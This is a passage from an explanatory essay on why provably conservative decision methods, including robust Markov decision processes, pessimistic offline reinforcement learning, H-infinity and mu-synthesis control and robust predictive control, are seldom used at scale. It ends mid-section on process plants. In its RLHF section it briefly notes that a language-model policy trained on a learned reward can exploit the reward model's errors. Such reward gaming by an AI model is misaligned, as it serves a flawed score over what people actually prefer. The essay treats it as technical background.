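# Why provably conservative learning methods are seldom used at scale

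## What a worst-case guarantee promises and what it needs

Provably conservative learning methods choose how a machine acts and come with a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that performance stays above a stated level for every possibility in a stated set. Engineers have developed them for industrial controllers, and computer scientists for programs that learn from records of past decisions or from people's judgements. The idea is about fifty years old. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces one branch of it to 1973, and Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, date the first published study in a neighbouring field to the same year. Gorissen and his co-authors found it remarkable that real-life applications still lagged behind the theory, since the methods suit the information users have and computers can solve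 many of the resulting problems. The size of that gap varies by field, but the proofs share the same form.

### Basic terms

At each step, a machine that acts repeatedly is in some state, such as the temperature and pressure of a reactor, and takes some action. A policy is a rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is an answer, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible answers. Each step yields a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because chance affects every run, designers compare policies by their average return. The value of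 a state is the average return a policy earns from that state onward.

In this literature, a model describes how the world responds to actions. It gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. (The "model" in "language model" means something else, a trained network.) Nobody has the true model of a complicated system, so designers estimate one from data. The simplest approach, called nominal design or certainty equivalence, treats the best estimate as true. Its weakness, according to Grand-Clément, is that returns depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and a policy that does well in the estimated model may do badly in another model close to it.

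The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy is learned from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. Coverage is how well the record includes the situations and actions that a policy would produce. A new policy usually leads the system into situations that the old behaviour seldom reached. Researchers call this mismatch between the data and the conditions of use distribution shift, and it can make estimates badly wrong.

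Sometimes the reward is an estimate too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs, and the score comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts which output people would prefer. Training that maximises this learned score alone may produce a policy that exploits the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so developers usually add a charge for moving away from a reference policy. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

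KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the probability of output x under the trained policy, Q(x) is its probability under the reference policy, and the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

### The highest floor

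In place of a single estimated model, a conservative designer writes down an uncertainty set, the collection of models of the world that the designer treats as possible. It might contain every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies. Write U for the set, M for a model, π for a policy and R(π, M) for the average return of π in M. The designer then solves

max over π of [ min over M in U of R(π, M) ]

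For each policy, the inner part finds the model in which that policy does worst. The outer part picks the policy whose worst result is highest. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then chooses the model from the set.

Let π* be the chosen policy, z its lowest return over U, and M₀ the true model. The proof takes two lines:

1. Since z is a minimum over U, R(π*, M) ≥ z for every M in U.
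2. If M₀ is in U, then R(π*, M₀) ≥ z.

A set built from data contains the true model only with some probability. If that probability is 95%, the policy achieves its guaranteed minimum with a probability of at least 95%. The probability may well be higher, because the policy can also achieve that minimum under some models outside the set. In an extreme case given by Gorissen and colleagues, the set holds only the best estimate and has no chance of containing the exact truth. Yet a limit that the design just meets at that estimate will still hold about half of the time if errors are equally likely to fall on either side. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) uses this gap to build sets that still deliver the stated probability but are much smaller than they would be if they had to contain the true model with that probability.

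### Four places where it can fail

The method has four parts: the uncertainty set, the search for the worst case, the search for the best policy, and the assumption that the set contains the real environment. The consequences are quite different depending on which part fails.

A badly chosen uncertainty set makes the method too conservative, meaning that it gives up performance to guard against possibilities that do not occur. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) observes that a very large set sometimes yields decisions too conservative for practical use. The simplest set is a box, which lets every uncertain quantity take its worst value at once and so gives full protection against a coincidence that hardly ever happens. Gorissen and colleagues list tighter sets, including one that limits the total deviation. By their formula, guarding against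 25 of 100 uncertain quantities being at their worst together is enough to keep the chance of a violation below 5%, provided the quantities are independent, bounded and centred on their estimates.

Finding the worst case can be impractical even for a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément shows that it is NP-hard for some convex sets (sets without dents or holes), and no known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly as the problem grows. The usual remedy is to assume a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses the behaviour of each state independently of the others. This turns the search into an ordinary planning problem that standard algorithms solve, but it makes the result more conservative. Suppose that a patient's unknown sensitivity to a drug governs the response in two conditions, and that the treatment policy does badly in one condition if sensitivity is high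 and in the other if it is low. A rectangular set allows sensitivity to be high in the first condition and low in the second, so the policy guards against a patient who cannot exist. According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), many applications have common underlying factors like this. A designer who keeps the more realistic set but searches it only roughly may miss the worst model, in which case the computed floor is too high and the guarantee does not hold.

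Finding the best policy is also strongly NP-hard for general sets, and the resulting policy can be awkward to use. Suppose one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but the designer doesn't know which is which. A policy that remembers the first outcome can choose correctly on every later visit, while one without memory can do no better than choose at random each time. Grand-Clément notes that policies with long memories are hard to store, and that randomised ones are hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in medicine. Failing to find the best policy is comparatively harmless, though, because the two-line proof doesn't require π* to be the best. A second-best policy with a correctly computed floor still has a valid guarantee, though a lower one.

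A worst-case guarantee holds only if the true model lies within the set of models considered, and mathematics cannot establish that it does. Gorissen and colleagues list among the basic assumptions of robust optimisation that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the actual data lie within the set. The true model can drift outside it as a catalyst ages, or when a hospital's new patients differ from those in its records. The guaranteed minimum that was computed does not change, and nothing in the calculation shows that it no longer holds.

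### A choice between two options

In a small example, option A has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials and option B has averaged 0.80 over 5, with every outcome between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from the true mean. In the one-sided form given in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017), the probability that the true mean is at least √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) below the observed average is at most δ, where n is the number of trials. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

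| Option | Trials | Observed average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.56 |
| B | 5 | 0.80 | 0.547 | 0.25 |

Nominal design picks B. Pessimism, which means choosing actions by a lower bound on their estimated value, picks A. This is a small case of the max-min problem. The uncertainty set contains every pair of true means at or above the two bounds, and the adversary sets each mean to its bound. Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Raising the joint confidence to 95% lowers the bounds to about 0.56 for A and 0.19 for B, so pessimism still picks A. If B kept averaging 0.80, pessimism would switch to B after 27 trials.

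The case for choosing A gets stronger as the number of options grows. Suppose 1,000 options each succeed half of the time, and each is tried five times. About 31 of them will have a perfect score by luck, and anyone who picks the highest average will pick one of those, though it will succeed only half of the time in future. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that one large overestimate can ruin the choice, while underestimates do little harm as long as some good option is not underestimated. They argue that most real tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and little data on nearly all of them, which are the conditions where lucky overestimates do the most damage. Pessimistic offline learning builds on this argument.

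Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, are more reserved. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best available option, and proved that choosing by lower bound, plain average or upper bound gives nearly the same worst-case regret. A designer who cares about the worst regret, rather than the worst return, therefore has no general reason to choose by lower bound. The rules still differ in individual cases. Choosing by lower bound does well when the record contains many trials of a good option and badly when all the well-tried options are poor. In simulations with two options, the lower-bound and upper-bound rules were each best in half of the cases; as the number of options grew, the lower-bound rule was best in nearly all. Its regret is at most twice the margin of the truly best option, provided that the margins hold. That caps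 the regret at about 0.08 if A is best, but if B is best the cap is above 1, which is useless because the scale ends at 1.

B is also a good choice if the aim is to do well on average. If each trial either succeeds or fails, and the designer thought every success rate for B equally likely before seeing any data, then four successes in five trials give B an expected success rate of 0.71 and a 77% chance of beating 0.60. In simulations in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), which used problems drawn from a known prior distribution, the policy that trusted its estimates earned more on average than the pessimistic one. The case for B is stronger when the choice is repeated. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained agents on data from one option that gives a reward half of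 the time, with no data on a second option. A sufficiently cautious agent stayed with the known option for all 100 rounds, however good the other was. An agent trained to do well on average across the plausible models tried the second option briefly, stayed with it if it was better, and lost only a little if it was worse.

So A is the wise choice for a surgeon who must choose once and cannot undo the result, but a poor choice for a website that can quickly test B on a few hundred visitors.

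### What scale means

One reason these methods are harder to use at scale is the number of states and parameters. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. Data that cover every policy would have to grow with the number of positions, so theorists look for proofs that need coverage of only one good policy.

Longer horizons also make planning harder. The computation most planning algorithms need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about ten. Errors in a learned model also compound as it predicts further ahead, a problem Ni and colleagues had to design around.

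Scale can also mean more installations. An uncertainty set describes a particular system, so a firm with a thousand plants must either build a thousand sets or build one large enough for all of them and accept its conservatism at every plant. The user has to specify the set, but the people who maintain the plants are seldom experts in the theory. Gorissen and colleagues wrote their guide partly because practitioners often misunderstand or misapply important steps. An operator who adjusts a setting to stop a nuisance alarm may unknowingly violate an assumption that the guarantee depends on.

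### Three fates of a method

Practitioners can do three things with a method that has a proof. They can use it with the proof, which requires that the proof's conditions hold in the running system and that somebody has grounds for believing they do. They can drop the method and rely on testing, alarms or a person who can intervene. Or they can replace it with a heuristic substitute, an altered version that is easier to run but lacks the proof. Buckman and colleagues observe that many deep-learning methods resemble a crude form of pessimism, which penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour, whether or not the data leave its value in doubt. They prove a bound for the crude form, but the bound does not apply to a method just because it resembles that form.

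It can be hard to tell from outside whether the proof still applies to a method in use. The procedure that Gorissen and colleagues recommend ends with a check for whether the solution is too conservative. If it is, the designer changes the uncertainty set or lets more of the decisions wait for data. The guarantee still holds if better data or a sharper theorem justifies a smaller set. But if the designer shrinks the set until performance looks acceptable, there is no longer a reason to believe it contains the true model, even though the equations and software are unchanged.

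## Robust control: guaranteed stability and its price

Stability is the most important guarantee in control engineering. A controller reads sensors and adjusts an actuator, such as a valve or a rudder, and the sensors then measure the effect, forming a feedback loop. Disturbances die away in a stable loop, but in an unstable one they grow until the machine hits a limit or breaks. In robust control, engineers try to prove stability for every model in an uncertainty set. This approach grew out of the failures of an earlier theory that relied on a single model.

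### An optimal controller with no margin

The earlier theory, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is a nominal design with two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to set the actuator. If the model is right, the combination minimizes the average of squared errors plus squared control effort. Early trials went badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recount a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theory's designs.

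Engineers already had a measure of this weakness, the gain margin, which is the range of factors by which the loop's real strength can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. By 1976, theorists had proved generous margins for the regulator alone, with every state measured exactly. According to Safonov and Fan, each actuator could lose half its strength or gain any amount without making the loop unstable, even if several changed at once. It was natural to hope that LQG would have similar margins.

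In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed with one small example that it does not. His machine has two states, and a dash marks a rate of change:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control signal, y is the measurement, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q demands tight control. Without control, both states grow without limit. Now let the real actuator deliver m times the signal it receives, while the filter's model still has m equal to 1. The optimal gains are f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter, and the loop can be stable only if

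m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

With q and σ both equal to 1, both gains are 4.24 and the upper limit is 1.056. A fuller calculation gives a lower limit of 0.92. The optimal controller therefore fails if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than the model assumes. Raising q and σ to 100 cuts the tolerated increase to 0.7%, and at 10,000 it is below 0.01%. Because raising them further can bring the margin as close to zero as desired, no fixed margin holds for all LQG controllers.

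A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is much simpler and tolerates far more on the same machine. It sets the actuator from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The one in the table comes from applying a standard tuning rule to a cruder model that omits the machine's tendency to run away. The other two controllers use q = 1, and the LQG controller also uses σ = 1.

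| Controller | Lowest m | Highest m | Delay tolerated (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with both states measured | 0.47 | no limit | 0.27 |
| LQG | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 0.08 |

The PID controller tolerates less delay than the LQG controller, because it responds about nine times as fast, and it does not minimise the LQG cost. An LQG designer can also keep the loop stable for any m between 0.47 and 167 by designing the filter as if the disturbance entered only through the actuator and were enormous (σ = 10¹²). But the optimisation does not show that this change is needed, so the designer has to check the margin separately.

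Doyle (1996) later wrote in *Robust and optimal control* that even the regulator's proven margins had been of no practical value, and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". He gave no argument there, but one reason is that a method's guaranteed margin covers only certain errors, and the machine may have others. The regulator's margin, for instance, assumes exact measurement of every state, which is possible on few machines.

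Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, pointed out that reinforcement learning applied to Doyle's example will, with unlimited data, arrive at the same fragile LQG controller. Adding more random disturbance during training made the stability margin smaller, because a disturbance differs from an error in the model. Multiplying the control signal by a random factor during training restored robustness. This is a heuristic substitute for a guarantee, since it exposes the policy to a sample of wrong models and proves nothing about the rest. Seiler left open whether anyone could certify the result.

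### From a margin to a set of models

In robust control, the designer first states how wrong the model may be, then looks for a controller that keeps the machine stable for any error within that limit. Seiler's example is a voice coil motor, a small electromagnetic actuator. Engineers measure the responses of many motors to vibrations at each frequency and fit one simple model to them. The responses vary around the model, more widely at high frequencies, and the designer draws an error bound that contains them. The uncertainty set is every linear system whose response lies within the bound.

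To reason about such a set, theorists needed a single number for the size of a system. They chose the H∞ norm (read "H-infinity"), which George Zames brought into control theory in 1981. If a system receives a steady vibration, it returns one at the same frequency, larger or smaller. The norm is the greatest amplification at any frequency:

‖T‖∞ = max over ω of σ̄(T(jω))

Here T(jω) is the system's response matrix at frequency ω, and σ̄ is its largest singular value, the most the matrix can amplify any combination of input signals. *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved* (Apkarian and Noll, 2017) gives the equivalent meaning in terms of energy. If the norm is 3, the output never has more than nine times the energy of the input.

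The small-gain test uses this number to prove stability. The designer splits the loop into two blocks, Δ for the unknown error and M for everything else, including the controller. If ‖M‖∞ × ‖Δ‖∞ is below 1, any signal that travels round the loop comes back smaller, so it dies away. The test dates from the 1960s, when theorists knew only that passing it was enough for stability. Doyle explains that robust control added the converse for the set of all stable linear systems up to a given size. If the test fails at that size, some Δ in the set destabilises the loop, so the test is not conservative for that set.

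The small-gain test becomes conservative when the real errors have a structure that the set does not capture. Suppose a pump and a valve deviate from the model by unknown factors δ₁ and δ₂ respectively, and that at some frequency M has the rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). An error signal from the valve then reaches the pump ten times as large, and one from the pump reaches the valve at a tenth of its size. The largest singular value of M is 10, so the test guarantees stability for errors of size up to 1/10 = 0.1.

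The perturbation behind that figure takes the signal at the pump and injects a tenth of it as an error at the valve. M multiplies the result by 10 on its way back to the pump, so the signal sustains itself. But if the pump and the valve are separate devices, the pump's signal cannot cause the valve's error. With independent errors, the only closed path runs through both devices, and one circuit multiplies a signal by δ₁ × 0.1 × δ₂ × 10 = δ₁δ₂. In matrix form, the loop reaches the edge of instability when

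det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δ₁δ₂ = 0

This requires at least one error to be 1 or larger. The exact margin is therefore 1, ten times the margin given by the small-gain test. A designer who relied on the simpler test might have slowed the controller or bought a better valve to prevent a fault that could not occur.

Doyle's structured singular value, μ, gives the exact answer. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest perturbation Δ that has the right structure and makes det(I − MΔ) zero. In the example, μ is 1, while the largest singular value is 10. Changing units gives the same result with ordinary calculations. If the valve's signals are expressed in units a tenth as large, the rows of M become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the largest singular value falls to 1. This change does not affect independent errors. According to Safonov and Fan, Doyle showed in 1982 that the best choice of units gives μ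 exactly for up to three independent complex errors (errors that can shift a signal's timing as well as its size). They also report that he and Safonov showed that year that finding the best choice is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably.

### What the guarantee costs

With more errors, or with errors in fixed physical quantities such as mass, the best choice of units may give only an upper bound on μ. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so software computes upper and lower bounds. If the upper bound is 1.25, the guarantee holds for all errors smaller than 0.8. If a separate search finds a destabilising error of size 1, the true margin lies between 0.8 and 1. The proof remains valid, but it covers only errors below 0.8, so the designer may have to be more cautious than the true margin requires.

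Designing a controller to make μ small is harder than checking a given one. The usual method, D–K iteration, computes the best controller (K) for fixed units (D), then the best units for that controller, and repeats. Each step is manageable, but the combined problem is not convex, so the procedure can stop at a controller that neither step improves even though a better one exists. The final controller still has a valid margin if its upper bound on μ is low enough, but failure to reach the target does not prove that the target is impossible.

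The controllers are also complicated. Doyle recalls that the first general solution, in 1984, produced very complicated formulas and controllers with many internal states. Much simpler formulas followed within a few years, but the standard controller still has as many states as the model, including the filters the designer adds to express the requirements. Apkarian and Noll worked on damping oscillations in a power system whose model has 90 states, one input and one output. By their formula, a controller with as many states as that model has 8,281 adjustable numbers, compared with four for a PID controller with a noise filter.

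An engineer who finds a PID loop too sluggish can turn up one setting and watch what happens. None of the 8,281 numbers has such a clear meaning. To change the behaviour, the engineer has to alter the weighting functions, which set how much each kind of error matters at each frequency, and rerun the whole design. Pittet, Mignot and Viaud (2017) write in *Attitude and active payload control* that, in the early work at the French space agency CNES, H∞ design was for experts who could tune the weighting functions and the solver.

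Robustness has a price in performance too. The sensitivity S measures how much of a disturbance gets through the loop at each frequency. Seiler uses a theorem of Hendrik Bode from 1945, which holds when the controller and the machine are both stable and their combined response falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero upward

If a controller halves disturbances across one band of frequencies, it has to amplify them elsewhere, for instance by doubling them across a band of equal width. An unstable machine requires even more amplification for the same reduction. This tradeoff applies to every controller. Faster control tends to raise the peak of the sensitivity function S, and a high peak means a small stability margin. An unnecessarily large uncertainty set reduces performance further.

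The choice of norm also adds some conservatism. The H∞ framework treats noise as if it were always concentrated at the loop's most sensitive frequency, whereas real noise usually spreads over many. Doyle says that this would seem misguided, except that it lets engineers treat noise and model error together. He writes that "we compromised on performance" to have one norm for everything.

### Proofs for the controllers engineers wanted

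Apkarian and Noll think that the H∞ theory of the 1980s was little used in practice because it produced full-order controllers, while practitioners wanted PID controllers and simple combinations of PID with filters. In their method, published in 2006, the engineer chooses the controller's structure and leaves a short list of settings, κ, free. The computer then searches for the settings that minimize the H∞ norm of the closed loop while keeping the loop stable.

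Smaller controllers are harder to optimise. The problem is essentially convex for full-sized controllers, but for several of the structures that matter in practice, even deciding whether any stabilising settings exist is NP-hard. The norm also has kinks, where the worst frequency jumps from one value to another, and ordinary methods that follow the slope downhill can fail there. Apkarian and Noll's algorithm first finds settings that stabilise the loop. It then combines slopes from several trial points into a simple local model of the norm and takes the step that works best in that model. If the real norm falls much less than predicted, the algorithm improves the model or shortens the step. The power-system problem had 81 settings to choose, and an older formulation based on matrix inequalities would have added 12,285 auxiliary unknowns.

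The search ends at a local optimum. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimization-Based Control Design Techniques and Tools*, call accepting this a "principled decision" that weakens the convergence certificates but works in practice. The search doesn't rule out better settings, and its failure doesn't prove that no solution exists. The controller it finds still has a guarantee, because once the settings are fixed, standard algorithms can check stability and compute the norm to high accuracy, and the small-gain argument then establishes stability under every perturbation up to the corresponding size.

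The guarantee is narrower when the uncertainty lies in physical quantities. Apkarian and Noll describe a "less ambitious but often more practical" approach, which tunes the controller against a finite list of models, such as a new machine, an aged one and one with a broken sensor. Some requirements are hard limits, and the rest are goals to meet as closely as possible. The result holds for the listed models but not necessarily for a machine that falls between them. Schoon and Theodoulis (2025), in *Review of H∞ Static Output Feedback Controller Synthesis Methods for Fighter Aircraft*, similarly criticize these methods because they cannot guarantee robustness to uncertainty in the plant as methods based on matrix inequalities can. A further global check can close part of this gap, and Apkarian and Noll recommend one where a proof is needed.

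The European comet probe Rosetta shows why a small controller can be worth the loss. It was the first mission to use robust H∞ control in space, according to Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*. In 2011 engineers discovered that one thruster had lost 7.4% of its efficiency, and the original controller could not compensate. Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz report in *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission* that the on-board system accepted controllers with at most eight states. Airbus designed new ones in March 2014 with hinfstruct, the MATLAB version of the method, and operators uploaded them in May, before the final approach to the comet. The claim that this saved the mission comes from the method's inventors and an Airbus engineer. Samad and colleagues say more soberly that some deterioration of the avionics made retuning necessary.

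### How industry rates the method

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its members which control technologies had had a high impact in practice and which would have one in the future. IFAC published the results in its March 2019 newsletter.

| Technology | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
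| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |

Predictive control, which repeatedly replans over a limited horizon, came from industry, and members with different backgrounds rated it about equally. They disagreed about robust control. Samad and colleagues report that 36% of members with an aerospace background rated its impact high, compared with 9% of those from the process industries (such as refining and chemicals) and 10% of those from the car industry. Among the process industry members, 44% saw little or no impact.

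These figures are the opinions of the 66 committee members, out of 77, who replied. The 36% in aerospace is five people out of 14, and the 9% in the process industries is three out of 34. Nobody counted installed controllers. Samad and colleagues think the answers partly reflect ignorance, because several members knew of substantial uses that others had not heard of, and companies often keep such uses confidential. They may be right, but the same would apply to predictive control, which scored more than twice as high.

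The forecast is hard to check. The newsletter gives its horizon as five years, which ended in 2023, while Samad and colleagues say the question covered ten. Since then, Schoon and Theodoulis have described hinfstruct and a similar program as the best-established methods for their kind of design problem. That suggests specialists in flight control have accepted structured synthesis, but it doesn't show whether opinion has shifted across industry as the committee expected.

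Samad and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice largely to how companies work. Certification is one obstacle, since verifying and validating a controller in commercial aviation often takes longer than designing it. Partly for this reason, airliners still fly with PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions, although engineers use advanced methods extensively to design and verify those loops. The mathematics of robust control may therefore be useful in such cases even when the controller itself doesn't include it.

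The number of copies of a controller also affects the choice of method. A chemical reactor may earn tens of millions of dollars a year, which easily pays for an on-site engineer to adjust its controller. A car maker installs one design in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and changing it later means a recall, so the maker needs confidence in the design before the sale. That need might favour provable methods, but a new method also has to run on existing hardware, which is often several generations behind a desktop computer, and work with equipment that may stay in service for decades.

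A new controller also has to beat an old one that engineers have been refining for years. In a separate IFAC survey, respondents from aerospace, energy and the process industries all ranked cost reduction first among the reasons for improving their products, while academic papers on control rarely treat it as an objective. Manual tuning also costs money. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Advanced Control Design for Automotive Powertrains* (2019) estimates that the car industry spends about $1 billion a year on developing and calibrating engine and transmission control. A method that reduced this spending would have a commercial case even if buyers placed no value on its proof.

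### Disk drives and satellites

In the largest deployment that Samad and colleagues describe, Seagate has shipped billions of disk-drive suspensions since 2007 with a main feedback controller designed by μ-synthesis, the method based on μ. Conditions are unusually favourable because the parts are nearly identical, engineers can measure how they vary, and a single design effort serves the entire production run.

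Spacecraft are made in small numbers, but they have large flexible parts and nobody can visit them for repairs. Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle, which carried cargo to the International Space Station on five missions between 2008 and 2015, used a robust controller to dock with an accuracy of about 2 cm. The only other craft then capable of automatic docking, the Russian Progress and Soyuz, were accurate to 8 to 9 cm, though the sensors may account for some or all of the difference.

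The most routine use of robust control in space is on telecommunication satellites. *The Impact of Control Technology* (Samad and Annaswamy, 2014) includes H∞ control of European telecommunication satellites among successes that went beyond simulation and laboratory demonstration. These satellites have long solar arrays that bend and vibrate when the satellite turns or fires a thruster. A controller that reacts at the wrong moment adds energy to the vibration. Engineers traditionally keep the controller slow and filter out the vibration, which limits pointing accuracy. ESA's *Robust Control Techniques for Large Satellites with Demanding Pointing Performances*, a project completed in 2014, aimed for pointing errors below 0.1 degrees on platforms with very large flexible parts. An uncertainty set suits this problem well because engineers know the physics of the arrays and are mainly unsure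 of the exact frequencies and damping.

Apkarian and colleagues reprint an account from Airbus, which used hinfstruct to design the station-keeping controllers of three Eurostar E3000 satellites. For regular production, Airbus added the program to its existing tuning tool, Neptune, where it supplied a high-quality first guess. Neptune then adjusted the settings to satisfy constraints that the H∞ calculation leaves out, such as nonlinear effects and components that run at different rates. The norm computed for the first guess doesn't apply to the adjusted controller, so engineers who want the guarantee have to recompute the norm for the settings used in flight.

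## Predictive control: worst-case planning against frequent replanning

Predictive control, which the IFAC committee rated far above robust control, handles uncertainty mainly by replanning often. Theorists have also developed worst-case versions, which plan for every disturbance in a stated set, but process plants have mostly kept using the ordinary version.

### Plan, act, measure, replan

Model predictive control (MPC) repeats four steps while the plant runs:

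1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps, within the plant's limits.
3. Apply only the first action.
4. Measure again at the next step and make a new plan.

N is the horizon. As in LQG control, the cost is usually a sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The calculation includes the limits directly, such as how far a valve can open. *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control* (Rawlings and McAllister, 2023) quotes a 1967 textbook that describes the procedure almost in passing. Engineers at the time lacked computers that could replan fast enough, and the process industries began to use the method in the 1970s.

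The plain version, nominal MPC, plans as if the model were exact and nothing disturbed the plant. Take a tank whose level follows

x⁺ = x + u + w

Here x is the level relative to its target and x⁺ is the level one step later. The controller chooses the flow u, which can add or remove at most 2 units per step, and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. If the level is 3, a nominal controller might plan to remove 2 units and then 1. If a disturbance adds 1 unit during the first step, the level is 2 instead of 1, so the next plan starts by removing 2. Replanning corrects for the disturbance one step later, even though the first plan did not account for it.

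### The Shell workshop

Min-max MPC plans against the worst disturbance:

min over u of [ max over w of cost(u, w) ]

In this formula, u is a sequence of N actions and w is any sequence of N disturbances from the stated set. The formula is the familiar worst-case problem, written for costs instead of returns. In 1988 a Shell research team applied it to a benchmark, the Shell Standard Control Problem, and presented the result at a workshop in Houston. The controller was no more robust in operation than a nominal design. Rawlings, who was there, recalls that the result puzzled everyone. A few years later the control theorist David Mayne explained that the team had optimised a fixed sequence of actions, whereas robustness requires optimising a policy, which can respond to what happens.

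The tank shows why. Over four steps the disturbances can add up to between −4 and 4, so under a fixed sequence of actions the final level may be up to 4 units from the planned level. Different actions shift the range of possible final levels but don't narrow it. If the cost is the final distance from the target, the worst-case disturbance adds 4 to the cost of every plan, so the min-max controller chooses the same actions as the nominal one.

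A fixed plan can also make an easy problem look impossible. No fixed sequence of four actions can guarantee that the level stays within 3 units of the target. But a controller that removes whatever excess it measures (u = −x) brings the level within 1 unit and keeps it there, provided the level starts within 2. The real controller corrects itself at every step, but the min-max calculation leaves out those corrections. *Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković, 2016) compares such a plan to a careless man crossing the street.

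### The cost of a plan that reacts

A plan that reacts to disturbances needs an action for every situation that may arise. Suppose the disturbance can take three values at each step. The first action is the same in every case, the second depends on which of the three values occurred at the first step, and the third depends on which of nine pairs occurred over the first two. Over ten steps there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible disturbance sequences, and the plan contains 29,524 actions, compared with ten in a fixed plan. The controller has to recompute this plan at every step.

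Stochastic MPC minimises the expected cost instead of the worst-case cost. According to Rawlings and McAllister, sampling s values per step over N steps makes the problem sᴺ times as large as the nominal one. In a worst-case problem with a linear model, checking only the extremes of each disturbance is enough, which reduces the number of sequences for the tank to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a plant with ten independent disturbances has 1,024 combinations of extremes at each step, and about 10³⁰ sequences over ten steps.

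### Tubes

Tube methods keep the reaction but fix its form in advance, so the computer has to optimise only one sequence of actions. Mayne (2019), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?*, sets out a simple version for linear systems. The controller plans a path z with actions v, as if there were no disturbance, and then applies

u = v + K(x − z)

K is a fixed gain that pulls the real state x back towards the planned one. If the model is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, subtracting the planned path from the real one shows how the error e = x − z develops:

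e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

This equation does not contain the plan, so the designer can work out before the plant runs how large the error can get, provided that K makes the error die away when nothing disturbs it and that w has a known bound. The possible states form a tube around the planned path. The designer tightens every limit by the width of the tube, and the controller solves an ordinary planning problem with these tighter limits.

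For the tank, K = −1 gives e⁺ = w, so the level is never more than 1 unit from the plan. If the real level must stay within 5, the planned level must stay within 4. Correcting the error can take up to 1 unit of flow, which leaves 1 of the 2 units for the plan. The level and flow stay within their limits as long as every disturbance lies between −1 and 1. In the abstract of a 2005 paper, which Raković reprints, he, Mayne and Maria Seron describe the calculation in their version as similar in complexity to that of conventional MPC.

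To keep the guarantee, the controller must hold some of its capacity in reserve. McAllister and Rawlings (2022), in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, analyse the same equation but also require the plan to end within 2 units of the target. Over four steps, a nominal controller can plan to remove 8 units, so it finds a plan from any level up to 10. A controller that allows for every disturbance can plan to remove 2 units in the first step, when there is no error yet to correct, but only 1 in each of the other three. It must also aim to finish within 1 unit of the target, so it finds a plan only from levels up to 6. It therefore finds no plan from a level of 8, although the nominal controller would bring the tank down safely from there in a few more steps.

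### Why process plants kept the plain version

In *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, Mayne (2015) asked whether research on these methods was going in the right direction. He had helped to invent tube methods himself. He judged the research by reference to the process industries, the largest users of predictive control.

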